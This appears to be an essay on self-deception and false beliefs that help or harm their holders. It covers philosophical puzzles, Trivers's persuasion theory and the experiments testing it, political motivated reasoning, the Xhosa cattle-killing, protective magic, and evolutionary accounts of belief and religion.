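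Suppose a man says that his unpublished novel is a masterpiece. If he has never read another novel and nobody has read his, he is ignorant. If he privately thinks the book is bad, he is lying. If a few friends have been polite about it and he believes them because he wants it to be true, that is wishful thinking. But if thirty publishers have rejected it for similar reasons and he has decided that none of them read past the first chapter, he is probably deceiving himself. The last two cases differ in degree, depending on how strong the evidence against him is.

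### Two puzzles about deceiving oneself

The word "self-deception" suggests that people do to themselves what liars do to others. *Self-Deception*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen, lists two apparent requirements for deceiving someone else. The deceiver must believe the opposite of what he communicates, and he must intend the other person to end up with a false belief. Each requirement is puzzling when the deceiver and the victim are the same person.

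The idea that a novelist could deceive himself into believing his bad book is good raises two paradoxes. In the first, which the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the static paradox, the novelist would have to believe both that his book is bad and that it is good. In the second, the dynamic paradox, he would have to trick himself while knowing about the trick. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* discusses someone who wants to believe he is the next Proust. If he knows he is trying to fool himself, that knowledge will get in the way.

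One solution is to spread the deception over time. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin imagines Mary, who wants to miss an unpleasant meeting three months away. She writes the wrong date in her diary, counting on her bad memory. By the time of the meeting she has forgotten the trick and believes the date in the diary, so she never holds both beliefs at once. But unlike the novelist's belief, hers is reasonable, because diaries are usually right.

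Another solution is to divide the mind, so that one part knows the truth and another doesn't. In 1979 the psychologists Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim looked for evidence of this by playing people recordings of voices, including their own. Some failed to recognise their own voice, though their skin reacted as it usually does when people hear themselves. Gur and Sackeim concluded that these people both knew and didn't know whose voice it was. Mele replies that a bodily reaction to a familiar voice is not a belief about whose voice it is.

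#### Mele's answer

Mele's own solution, as the title of Mele (1998), *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues*, suggests, is to stop treating self-deception as a version of lying to someone else. In his book *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), he argues that a person enters self-deception in acquiring a belief if:

1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats relevant evidence in a way that a desire or emotion has biased.
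3. This biased treatment causes the belief.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

None of these conditions requires a plan or a second, contradictory belief. The novelist only has to read each rejection letter for signs of carelessness and spend more time thinking about his friends' praise. He might sincerely say at every stage that he was trying to be fair.

Mele also explains how a desire can bias people who aren't trying to fool themselves, drawing on research into how people avoid the mistakes that matter most to them. Suppose a CIA agent is accused of treason. His parents would find it terrible to wrongly think him guilty, so they need much more evidence to believe it than his colleagues, who could die if they wrongly trusted him. These differing standards of evidence resemble the decision thresholds in error management theory, except that the stakes affect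 what people believe as well as what they do. Mele's explanation also covers a jealous husband who becomes convinced of an affair that he hopes isn't happening.

Choosing evidence selectively does not make people overconfident on average if they interpret it correctly. Suppose half of all students are good at maths, and a test is right three times out of four. A student with a credence of 0.5 that she is good at maths takes the test. If the result is good, her credence rises to 0.75 and she stops. If it is bad, her credence falls to 0.25 and she takes another test. A good second result raises her credence to 0.5, and a bad one lowers it to 0.1.

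| Result | Share of students | Final credence |
|---|---|---|
| Good first test | 50% | 0.75 |
| Bad, then good | 19% | 0.5 |
| Bad, then bad | 31% | 0.1 |

Retesting raises the share of students with a credence of at least 0.5 from 50% to 69%, but it leaves the others with a lower credence than one test would have, and the average is still 0.5. Kelly's investigator, who looks further only when the news is bad, can likewise get pleasant beliefs more often, but she can't expect to raise her average credence. Students can raise the average only by misreading the evidence. If each took one test and dismissed a bad verdict as unfair, half would have a credence of 0.75 and half would stay at 0.5, for an average of 0.625.

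### Trivers's theory

People often misread evidence about their own ability, which is puzzling because it leads them to make worse choices. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that an animal might deceive others better if it didn't know it was deceiving them. On this account, an animal that lived alone would gain nothing by misrepresenting the world to itself.

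The fullest statement is by von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. Their argument has four premises:

1. People often gain by making others believe something false.
2. Other people catch liars partly by signs of strain, such as nervousness or stilted speech.
3. People who believe what they are saying don't show these signs.
4. The advantage of being believed is often greater than the harm done by the false belief.

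In "The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception" (2011), William von Hippel and Robert Trivers conclude that natural selection favoured biased beliefs in people who have to persuade others. They also argue that self-deception saves the mental effort of keeping a lie consistent, and that people who discover the falsehood may punish a sincere speaker less than a liar. They think people can deceive themselves because some mental processes are separate from others. For example, a person could have an accurate unconscious memory and a flattering conscious one.

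Nobody doubts the first premise, but the second has much less support than the theory needs. The psychologist Aldert Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, objects that von Hippel and Trivers give no evidence that people are good at detecting lies and that the research contradicts them. A 2006 review by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, covering more than 20,000 judges, found that people correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. An earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of deception and found that many had little or no connection with lying.

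Most of these studies used strangers who told unimportant lies and faced no questions. People who know each other well and have a lot to lose might detect lies better. Even slight skill adds up over many judgements. If a listener has a 54% chance of judging each statement correctly and her judgements are independent, she has about a 79% chance of judging most of 101 statements correctly. In practice, her errors probably wouldn't be independent, because the same habit, such as a shy person's averted eyes, would mislead her repeatedly.

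The second premise has a further problem. In 2002 Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students how they had discovered a lie someone told them. Most had learned from other people, physical evidence or a confession, and very few had relied only on how the liar behaved at the time. Believing one's own story doesn't prevent discovery through a witness or a receipt. At best, it lets the speaker honestly claim afterwards to have made a mistake.

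On the third premise, Vrij points out that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. This is a fair point about the word "liar", but the theory only needs them to be convincing. *Protesting too much*, by McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, raises a more serious difficulty by questioning whether self-deceivers are credible. Self-deceivers often repeat their claims almost like a ritual, and what they say may differ from what they think. The commentary suggests that the speaker is partly trying to signal to himself. A husband who says every week how happy his marriage is may be reassuring himself, and his friends may conclude that he is unhappy.

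### Experiments on persuasion

When von Hippel and Trivers published their article, most of the evidence concerned how people protect their view of themselves, and few experiments had tested whether self-deception helps them persuade others. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) set out to test this in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*. They offered about 300 people online a bonus for writing a persuasive text about a man called Mark. Some had to make him seem likeable, others unlikeable, and the rest had to describe him as they saw him.

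The writers first watched short videos of Mark, and could stop whenever they liked. In one version he behaved well at first and then got worse, and in the other he behaved badly at first and then improved. Writers who had to make him seem likeable stopped sooner if the early videos were flattering. They then had a better opinion of him, and other participants found their texts more convincing. The reverse happened with writers who had to make him seem unlikeable.

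These writers resemble Kelly's investigator more than the novelist. They had seen Mark behave well, so it was reasonable for them to think well of him, and they had no reason to expect that the next videos would be worse. Their texts might also have been better simply because the writers had fewer awkward facts to leave out. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier finds the concept of self-deception misleading because no part of a person is deliberately fooling another part.

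#### Convincing an interviewer

*Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) separated the two steps of the theory. In Munich, 288 people took an intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 later by convincing interviewers that they had done well. Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. Half of each group is in the top two, so the average answer should be 50%.

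| | Not told about the interviews | Expecting to persuade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment (288 people) | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 points |

The first result was fragile. It was barely significant (p = 0.049), and excluding one person in the control group, who had given a probability of 5%, raised the p-value above 0.05. The follow-up is a proper replication with a clearer result (p = 0.006). The combined difference across the two experiments is modest, at about 0.31 standard deviations.

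Participants could win €3 for accurate answers. The payment worked like the tickets with an unknown price, so the average loss from a mistaken credence is half its squared error multiplied by €3. If someone's real chance is 50%, they lose about 0.9 cents on average with a credence of 57.8% and 2.2 cents with a credence of 62%. The contestants' extra confidence therefore reduced their expected winnings by little more than one cent, which is too small a loss to show that they would have kept the belief if more had been at stake.

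Next, the researchers changed the contestants' confidence at random. Each contestant saw a black or red ball that a computer had drawn from one of two urns. The chance of a black ball was 75% for those in the top two and 25% for everyone else, so some people got misleadingly good or bad news about themselves. The people who hadn't expected to persuade anyone now became the interviewers. Each contestant sat in front of four of them and stated, in one sentence, the probability that he or she was in the top two. Interviewers could win money by judging correctly.

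Contestants who drew a black ball received ratings 5.7 points higher than others of the same ability. The researchers estimate that each extra point of private confidence raised an interviewer's rating by about 0.32 points. The estimate fell to 0.29 points when they controlled for the number the contestant said aloud, so interviewers also seem to have responded to something in the face, voice or posture. This is the best evidence for the third premise, though it comes from only 96 contestants. It shows that confidence persuades, but someone who is confident because she drew a black ball isn't deceiving herself.

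Together, the two steps suggest that the extra 4.2 points of confidence from self-deception would raise the ratings by about 1.3 points. That could be worthwhile, since a gain of one percentage point in the chance of winning €15 is worth 15 cents. But lying may have raised ratings more. Each extra point that contestants claimed aloud went with a rating 0.28 points higher, so an accurate contestant who added 20 points to her stated number might have gained 5.7. This estimate is less secure than the one for confidence because contestants chose their own numbers, but it suggests that an interviewer who hears one sentence from a stranger isn't hard to deceive.

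Higher ratings for one contestant also meant lower ratings for others, because each interviewer's ratings of the four had to add up to 200. If all four became equally confident, none would benefit.

In a third of the sessions, interviewers first spent three minutes reading advice on detecting lies. By chance, very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, so the researchers couldn't separate confidence from ability. This makes the apparent finding, that these interviewers ignored confidence and recognised real ability, unreliable. Repeating the test with more misleading draws would be valuable, because Trivers's theory predicts that self-deception matters more when listeners are better at spotting lies.

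#### Other tests

Soldà and three colleagues (2020) tested all the steps together. Participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could look for information about their performance, they searched in ways that tended to bring good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive. This supports the theory, but as in the 2017 experiment, one of the researchers was von Hippel, a main proponent of the theory.

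Schwardmann, van der Weele and Egon Tripodi moved from the laboratory to two international debating competitions in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2022. Organisers assign debaters a side at random, so any difference in opinion between the two sides must come from having to argue for them. Debaters became more confident in their own side's case and more inclined to accept factual claims that favoured it, even when they were paid for accurate answers. They also gave more money to charities in line with their side. Their views changed before the debates began, and hearing the other side's arguments did little to reverse the change. The debaters were not defending their self-image, since they hadn't chosen their side. But preparing a case means looking for arguments on one side, so some of the change may simply come from having thought of more arguments for that side.

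A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues bears on the fourth premise. They gave pairs of people the documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned one to be the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and asked them to agree on a payment. If they failed, a judge's decision set the payment and both had to pay legal fees. When people knew their role before reading the documents, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. People who read the evidence as advocates came to think that the judge would favour them, so they refused settlements that would have left both sides better off.

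Whether the fourth premise holds therefore depends on what else the belief affects. For the contestant in Munich, it otherwise affected only a €3 prize. A negotiator relies on her belief to decide when to settle, and a job applicant who has convinced an employer, and himself, that he can do a job then has to do it. It also matters whether other people find out that the belief is false. In 2019 Tenney, Moore and three colleagues reported that overconfident people made a better impression at first. Once observers learned how badly these people had performed, they thought less of those who had stated their confidence in words. They did not think less of those who had only looked confident, unless the confidence clearly referred to a claim that had proved false.

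### When error is free to the person who makes it

If people deceive themselves less when false beliefs would harm them, they are probably least careful about beliefs that hardly affect them. The economist Bryan Caplan applies this idea to politics in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). He calls it rational irrationality, meaning that being epistemically irrational can be instrumentally rational.

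Suppose a trade policy would cost each of 100 million people $10,000, and one voter's chance of deciding the election is one in ten million. By voting for the policy, she lowers her own expected income by a tenth of a cent. If she gets any pleasure from believing that the policy is good for the country, that pleasure easily outweighs the loss. But if most voters are careless for the same reason, the policy passes and the 100 million people lose a trillion dollars in total.

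Brunnermeier and Parker's model of pleasant beliefs gives the same result, because the best amount of exaggeration grows as the stakes fall. If the stakes in the ticket example fell to a quarter of their size, the optimistic buyer would do best to be certain. For a single vote, the stakes are millions of times smaller.

Caplan thinks voters relax their standards and accept appealing arguments that they would question if their own money were at stake, rather than knowingly choosing to believe falsehoods. This is close to Mele's account and avoids the same puzzles.

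The theory differs from rational ignorance, an older theory on which voters don't learn about politics because learning takes effort and one vote hardly matters. Ignorance alone may do little damage. If 98% of a million voters choose between two policies at random and 2% know which is better, the better one gets about 51% of the vote and is practically certain to win. But if the uninformed 98% favor the worse policy by 52 to 48, the better one gets about 49% and loses. Caplan's argument therefore requires voters' errors to tend in the same direction.

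Caplan's main evidence is a 1996 survey that asked about 1,500 members of the public and 250 economists the same questions about the American economy. The public was much more worried, for example, about foreign aid as a cause of economic problems. Caplan estimated what the public would think if it had an economist's training but the same incomes, jobs and party loyalties, and much of the difference remained. This is good evidence that many people make similar errors, but weaker evidence that they make them because the errors are pleasant. The benefits of foreign trade are hard to understand, and people could go wrong about them in the same direction without wanting to.

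### Beliefs that show which side one is on

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, emphasises how other people react to a person's beliefs, whereas Caplan's voter may enjoy hers in private. A person's opinion about climate change has practically no effect on the climate, but in some communities the wrong opinion could lose him friends or customers. Kahan argues that people therefore handle evidence on such questions in ways that protect their standing in their group, which he calls identity-protective cognition.

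In an experiment published in 2017, Kahan, Ellen Peters and two colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of results to interpret. In one version, the results were from a test of a skin cream:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

More people's rashes improved with the cream than without it, but many more people used it. The share who improved was 75% with the cream and 84% without, which suggests the cream made rashes worse. Most participants got this wrong, though those who were good with numbers did better. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. They did better when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among those who were poor with numbers and 45 points among those who were good with them. Kahan and colleagues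 concluded that people who are good with numbers use that skill to defend their side.

Later studies support only part of this. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand again found that people did better when the answer suited their politics, but the advantage was no larger among people who were better with numbers. A Swedish group led by Emil Persson reached a similar conclusion in a preregistered replication. The original study's best-known claim, that numerical ability makes partisans more biased, is therefore doubtful.

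The remaining effect may come from prior beliefs rather than loyalty. Someone who already believes, on good evidence, that gun bans reduce crime has reason to doubt a table that seems to suggest otherwise and to check the arithmetic, because a result that contradicts well-supported beliefs is more likely to be a mistake. A person protecting her standing in her group and a person relying on what she already knows can therefore give the same answers. To tell them apart, an experiment has to change what the group would think of the answer without changing what the person knows.

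In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Daniel Williams argues that people unconsciously form some beliefs according to how others are likely to react, and that others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. He expects people to form beliefs this way most when the truth matters little to them in practice and the social consequences matter a lot. He thinks this tendency helps to explain positive illusions and identity-protective cognition.

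Beliefs that outsiders find absurd can be good evidence of loyalty to a group, because people have little other reason to hold them. This may help to explain why groups sometimes value such beliefs. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be a loyal member of a group or an outsider. If 90% of members and 50% of outsiders hold a sensible opinion, hearing it from him raises the chance that he is a member only to 64%. If 60% of members and 1% of outsiders hold a bizarre opinion, hearing that raises the chance to 98%.

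### Beliefs or professions?

If a group treats expressing a belief as a badge of membership and rewards people for it, a member could say what the group wants to hear while privately believing what the evidence supports, and so get the reward without the error. McKay and Dennett make a similar point about cautious policies. They define a belief as a state in which the organism endorses something as actually being so, and a person can say a sentence without being in that state.

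People seem to make some political claims without believing them. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of the crowd at that ceremony and one of the much larger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. They asked some of them which photograph showed more people. Of those who had voted for Trump, 15% chose the one with the smaller crowd, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. These Trump voters could probably see which crowd was larger, but recognised the photographs and answered in support of their side.

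John Bullock, Alan Gerber and two colleagues found in 2015 that paying small sums for correct answers more than halved the gap between Democrats and Republicans on factual questions about politics. Adding a small payment for answering "don't know" reduced the gap by about 80%. Much of the apparent disagreement therefore came from people cheering for their party or guessing. But people who are paid may give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct, rather than the one they believe. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found that large gaps remained even with payments, which suggests that many partisans do believe what they say.

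Behaviour can help show whether people believe what they say when surveys can't settle it. In 2016 many Americans said they believed that a Washington pizzeria was holding children captive. Mercier notes that most of them did almost nothing about it, and that one left a one-star review. People who think children are in danger a few miles away don't act like that. But one man drove to the restaurant with a rifle to free them, so he did believe it. Kahan describes people who are in between, such as a farmer who denies climate change among his neighbours but plans for it when he chooses crops and insurance, where an error would reduce his income.

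Williams's theory requires that people actually hold the beliefs, so he has to explain why they don't just pretend to. He relies on a version of Trivers's second premise, that others watch for insincerity and punish it. This is more plausible for loyalty than for a one-sentence interview. A member of a church or party spends years among people who know him well, and he has to defend its views on the spot, remember which opinions he is supposed to have and look pleased at the right moments, all of which is easier if he is sincere. But the explanation also depends on how much the group cares what its members think privately, and many groups seem satisfied if nobody disagrees aloud.

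Professing a belief may also lead someone to hold it. The debaters didn't choose their side and had no loyalty to it, yet preparing to argue for it changed some of their opinions. Someone who repeats a group's claims for years, mostly to people who agree, has far more practice at arguing for them and hears far fewer objections.

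## Beliefs that lower the holder's survival or reproduction

Kahan's farmer can deny climate change among his neighbours without harm because he ignores that opinion when choosing crops. In 1856 most farmers in the Xhosa kingdom, in what is now the Eastern Cape of South Africa, acted on a belief they shared with their neighbours. They killed their cattle and destroyed their corn, and tens of thousands starved.

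Few false beliefs have harmed their holders so much. Other false beliefs endanger individuals but protect their group. Accurate beliefs can also lower fitness if they help a person get something she wants more than descendants.

### The Xhosa cattle-killing

By 1856 the Xhosa had lost several wars against the British Cape Colony, and a lung disease was destroying their herds. The disease had arrived in southern Africa in 1853 with a shipload of bulls and went on to kill more than 100,000 Xhosa cattle. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle.

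In April 1856 a teenage girl called Nongqawuse said the spirits of the dead had told her that the dead would rise and healthy new cattle would appear if the Xhosa killed all their cattle, destroyed their corn and stopped planting. Peires (1987), in *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing*, estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed some 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved to death, and at least another 40,000 left home to look for food.

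These figures are rough. The number of cattle comes from a colonial official's letter, and the number of deaths from a newspaper and a bishop, though both agree with Peires's own estimates. *'Soft' Believers and 'Hard' Unbelievers in the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1986) explains that the 85% is based on population counts in the seven chiefdoms that suffered most, where only 16.6% of the men present in January 1857 remained in December. Some who stayed were believers, so 85% could be too low, but it could also be too high because the method counts any unbeliever who fled the famine as a believer.

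Peires argues that the prophecy made sense to the Xhosa given their other beliefs. They often blamed epidemics on witchcraft, so it was reasonable for them to think their cattle were contaminated. Missionaries had been teaching them for decades that the dead would rise, and believers quoted the Bible in support of Nongqawuse.

The disease also made obeying seem less of a sacrifice. An owner who expected to lose 80 of his 100 cattle anyway would give up only 20 by killing them all, and he could eat the healthy ones. The disease never reached the herds of Chief Anta, and his was the only Xhosa chiefdom that took no part. Chief Feni refused for almost a year but started killing when his own cattle fell ill, although the prophecies had already failed several times. But almost all of the neighbouring Mfengu refused, even though some of them lost 90% of their cattle, so the disease can't be the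 whole explanation.

Believers expected the dead to rise in August 1856. When they didn't, Nongqawuse and her uncle blamed the people who had kept their cattle, saying the new herds couldn't appear until all the old ones had died. The same thing happened in November, January and February. Each failure made believers angrier with the unbelievers, and they could explain any failure as long as someone still refused to obey.

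### How a harmful belief can spread

Most Xhosa never met Nongqawuse. According to Peires, they relied on rumours and on the judgement of people they trusted, above all their king, Sarhili, who supported her. Relatives threatened some of those who hesitated. Some who did visit her came away unbelievers. One of them, Mjuza, had been ready to believe her until he met her and decided she was a fake.

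Relying on other people's beliefs is usually sensible, because nobody can find out alone which local plants are poisonous. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study how cultures evolve, argue that natural selection has given us rules of thumb about whom to copy, such as copying the majority or people with prestige. These rules work well on average, but they can spread a harmful belief when the majority or the prestigious person is wrong.

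Copying the majority makes common beliefs more common, whether or not they are true. Suppose everyone asks three people chosen at random and adopts the view that most of them hold. If 60% of people start with a belief, 65% will hold it after one round and 72% after two. If 40% start with it, the share will fall to 35% and then 28%. A strange new belief therefore needs some other help to get started, which the support of a respected king could provide.

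In *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins introduced the word "meme" for an idea or habit that spreads by copying, much as genes do. The ideas people pass on most become common, whether or not they are accurate or good for anyone. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes* points out that a meme for martyrdom can succeed, whereas a gene for sterility would die out.

#### A small model

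Suppose that 100 of 1,000 adults hold a belief that leads them to have fewer children. The other 900 raise one child each on average, or two per couple, while the believers raise 0.8. Children start with their parents' view, so the next generation has 900 nonbelievers and 80 believers.

Each young adult then discusses the belief with one other young adult, chosen at random. About 73 of the unbelievers will talk to a believer. If believers persuade 40% of them, 29 will convert, making 109 believers out of 980 people. The believers' share will have risen from 10% to 11.2%, even though believers had fewer children. If believers persuade only 20%, their share will fall to 9.7%.

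Let s be the proportion by which the belief reduces the number of children, and c the chance that a believer persuades an unbeliever. A rare belief will spread if:

(1 − s)(1 + c) > 1

In the example, 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12, so the belief spreads. More than half the population will hold it after 16 generations, and eventually almost everyone will. The population will then shrink by a fifth each generation. If each believer talked to five people and persuaded a quarter of them, even a belief that halved their number of children could spread, because 0.5 × (1 + 5 × 0.25) = 1.125.

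The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, are an extreme case. They grew to several thousand members in nineteenth-century America by winning converts and taking in orphans, but almost disappeared once few people joined. The Xhosa prophecy spread within months, before people had begun to starve in large numbers, so its spread didn't depend on a new generation.

The model unrealistically treats everyone as equally easy to persuade. Peires found that the strongest opponents of the cattle-killing were mostly wealthy men who had started trading with the colony, while believers tended to be committed to the older custom of sharing food with neighbours. The Xhosa called believers "soft", meaning they put duty to others before self-interest, and unbelievers "hard", a word that also meant stingy. Refusing to believe therefore looked selfish, and, as with other loyalty beliefs, some people complied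 without believing. A councillor called Gxabagxaba killed his cattle because his king had ordered it, though he still rejected the prophecy.

### Magic that protects a village

A false belief can harm the person who holds it but help the group. *Why Being Wrong Can Be Right* (Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra, 2017) describes Bulambika, a village in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo that a militia regularly attacked. In 2012 an elder dreamed that his ancestors had taught him to make young men bulletproof. He gave a powder to a goat and asked people to shoot at the animal, and it survived.

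The young men then stayed to fight instead of running away, at first with only machetes. Some died, but the magic was supposed to work only for people who followed certain rules, such as not drinking rainwater or eating cucumbers. So other villagers could always conclude that the dead men had broken one, much as the Xhosa blamed unbelievers. When the researchers arrived in 2015, the village had been at peace for two years.

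In their model, two villagers choose how hard to fight. If their efforts are e₁ and e₂, each gains √(e₁e₂) from the defence and bears a cost of half the square of their own effort. Fighting harder is more worthwhile if the other villager fights hard too. When both judge the cost accurately, each chooses an effort of 1/2 and has a net gain of 0.375. If both think fighting is half as costly as it is, each chooses an effort of 1 and has a net gain of 0.5, the most they can both get.

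The table extends the model to pairs in which only one villager believes in the magic. It shows the payoff to the villager named on the left, assuming each villager knows how hard the other will fight.

| | Other villager judges the cost accurately | Other villager thinks it is half as high |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the cost accurately | 0.375 | 0.530 |
| Thinks it is half as high | 0.354 | 0.500 |

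A villager with accurate beliefs does better than a believer whatever the other villager thinks, because she takes fewer risks and benefits from the other's courage if he is a believer. But two believers do better than two villagers with accurate beliefs.

A weaker version of the belief can benefit the believer as well as the village. Someone who underestimates the cost by only a quarter gets 0.385 with an accurate partner, slightly more than the 0.375 that an accurate person would get. Her extra effort encourages her partner to fight harder, which more than makes up for the extra risk. Her belief works like the mistaken firm's commitment to a high output, but only if her partner can tell how hard she will fight.

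Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra suggest that the strong belief could spread through competition between villages, since villages that hold it are more likely to survive. This requires groups that differ from one another and don't mix much, which they argue is true of the region's villages and militias. The belief could also spread if people copy those who are better off, because villagers with 0.375 may copy a neighbouring village where everyone has 0.5. Within a mixed village, though, copying would make the belief less common, because the accurate person has 0.530 and the believer 0.354. Whether imitation spreads the belief therefore depends on whether people compare themselves more with other villages or with people in their own.

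The evidence that the magic saved Bulambika is weak. Its fighters belonged to a movement that covered many villages, and they captured guns along the way. A village that trusted in the same magic and lost might not have been there for researchers to visit in 2015. Nunn and Sanchez de la Sierra had information on 53 armed groups, 46 of which used this kind of magic. If almost every group uses it, it can't explain why one group beats another.

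Similar beliefs could help a community by frightening thieves, but fear can also do harm. Butinda, Lameke and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of African Traditional Religion for Economic Behavior*, found that beer sellers in the same region overestimate the risk of theft, so they keep less stock and run out more often.

### Agents that misjudge their own payoffs

In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated how a false belief that helps a group could evolve without competition between separate groups. Their agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In one version, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.3 and the cooperator gets −0.3.

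The agents don't know these payoffs. Each inherits a belief about what the game pays, learns from experience how often others cooperate, and then chooses whatever seems best for itself. The simulation places 500 agents in a network, each with three neighbours. In every round a tenth of them die, and neighbours' offspring replace them. Neighbours with higher real payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and offspring inherit their parent's beliefs with occasional small changes.

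In this version, most agents came to believe that cooperating was better for them, and most cooperated. No agent ended up with a correct view of the game. In a harsher version, where a lone defector got 1.9 and a lone cooperator got −0.9, most agents developed a roughly correct view and defected.

An agent that suddenly saw the true payoffs could gain by defecting. In the first version, it would get 1.3 instead of 1 from each meeting with a cooperator, or 3.9 instead of 3 from its three neighbours, and each neighbour would get −0.3 instead of 1 from meeting it. But its offspring would settle next to it and defect too, and its advantage would shrink as defectors clustered together. With one defecting neighbour and two cooperating ones, it would get only 2.6, less than the 3 a cooperator gets when all its neighbours cooperate.

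The simulated agents always choose what they think is best for themselves, so they can cooperate only if they are wrong about the payoffs. A person who disliked cheating her neighbours would make the same choices without any false belief. Kaznatcheev and colleagues say that their agents' inner payoffs could represent emotions, such as a dislike of inequality, as well as misperceptions. The simulation therefore explains how a tendency to cooperate can evolve, but it is weaker evidence that the tendency requires false beliefs.

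*Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) extends the idea to larger groups. Suppose five people can each pay 1 into a fund, which triples the money and shares it equally among them. Each contribution returns only 0.6 to the person who made it, so a selfish person with accurate beliefs pays nothing. But if everyone pays, each gains 2. In this model, an agent pays whenever it thinks its share of the benefit is greater than its contribution. Agents with very different perceptions can coexist, with some exploiting others, so the population doesn't settle on one useful misperception.

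### Accurate beliefs that reduce the number of descendants

Suppose a couple want no more children for the next ten years. One method of contraception fails for 1% of couples a year, and another for 13%. Their chance of avoiding pregnancy over the ten years is 90% with the first method and 25% with the second. Accurate beliefs about these failure rates help the couple choose the first method, which gets them what they want but lowers their reproductive fitness.

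In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich explains such cases by distinguishing people's interests from those of their genes. A gene's "interests" are whatever makes copies of it more common. Evolution gave people a desire for sex because sex usually led to children. Prospect's *What drives the human* notes that people who use contraception satisfy this desire without having children.

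People can hold beliefs that lower their survival or reproduction because human genes don't specify exactly what a person should do in each situation. Susan Blackmore describes a comparison with a robot on Mars. Signals take too long for engineers on Earth to steer it, so they have to give it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. Similarly, evolution gave people general desires and the intelligence to satisfy them in new ways, some of which don't help spread their genes.

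"Adaptive" and "useful to me" therefore don't mean the same thing, and a belief can be either one without the other.

| | Raises fitness | Lowers fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the person achieve her goals | Believing that a tiger is dangerous | Knowing which contraceptive is reliable |
| Works against her goals | Believing that a contraceptive can't fail, and having a child she didn't want | Believing that killing one's cattle will bring back the dead |

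Parents with small families can do more for each child, and in 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested whether this offsets the effect of having fewer children on long-run fitness. They used records of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants. People who had fewer children also had fewer descendants in later generations, although people from smaller families did better at school and earned more, and so did their own children.

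Knowing about contraception reduces births only if people want fewer children, and Richerson and Boyd suggest that this wish spreads partly by copying. People often admire those who succeed in careers that require long training, and these successful people often start families late. Admirers who copy them may also copy the late start.

Stanovich wants people to examine the ideas they got from their culture as well as the desires they got from their genes. This makes it harder to say which goals are a person's own, since even the wish for a career comes from genes or culture. One reasonable test is whether the person would still want something after learning where the wish came from. Many people would still want the career, but few Xhosa would have wanted to go on trusting the cattle-killing prophecy if they had known what would happen.

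Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, think that critics of human reasoning use the wrong standard. In *Adaptationism* (2021), they argue that mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed their methods for modern purposes, such as producing scientific knowledge, and that nothing justifies treating those purposes as the measure of human rationality. This is a good reason not to call a mind defective because it does badly at tasks our ancestors never faced. But a couple choosing a contraceptive today have their own goals, and knowing that a mistake would have been good for their ancestors' genes doesn't help them achieve those goals.

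### Where does religious belief come from?

Researchers disagree about whether religious belief is an adaptation, a by-product of other abilities or a product of culture. An adaptation is a trait that natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors survive or reproduce.

The case for adaptation is that religion helped people to cooperate. Johnson and Bering propose that fear of watchful gods kept people from cheating. The biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that religions helped whole groups to act together and so to outcompete other groups. In 2003 Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler studied 83 communes in nineteenth-century America. Religious communes lasted longer if they demanded more sacrifices of their members, such as giving up alcohol or certain foods, but secular ones didn't. This is good evidence that demanding religions hold groups together. It doesn't show that selection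 gave people a genetic tendency to believe in gods, because a commune can last by recruiting new members.

The by-product explanation is that religious beliefs come from abilities that evolved for other purposes. Just as animals flee from harmless rustles, people may be quick to suspect that someone is behind a storm or an illness. The anthropologists Pascal Boyer and Scott Atran argue that such habits of mind make invisible beings easy to imagine and remember. Dawkins compares religion to a moth flying into a candle. Moths steer by distant lights such as the moon, a method that worked well before there were candles.

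This explains why people everywhere find gods easy to think about, but not why they worship some gods and not others. Will Gervais and Joseph Henrich point out that Zeus is as easy to imagine as ever, yet almost nobody worships him now. They think people also need to see others take a god seriously, for example by making sacrifices, before they worship it themselves.

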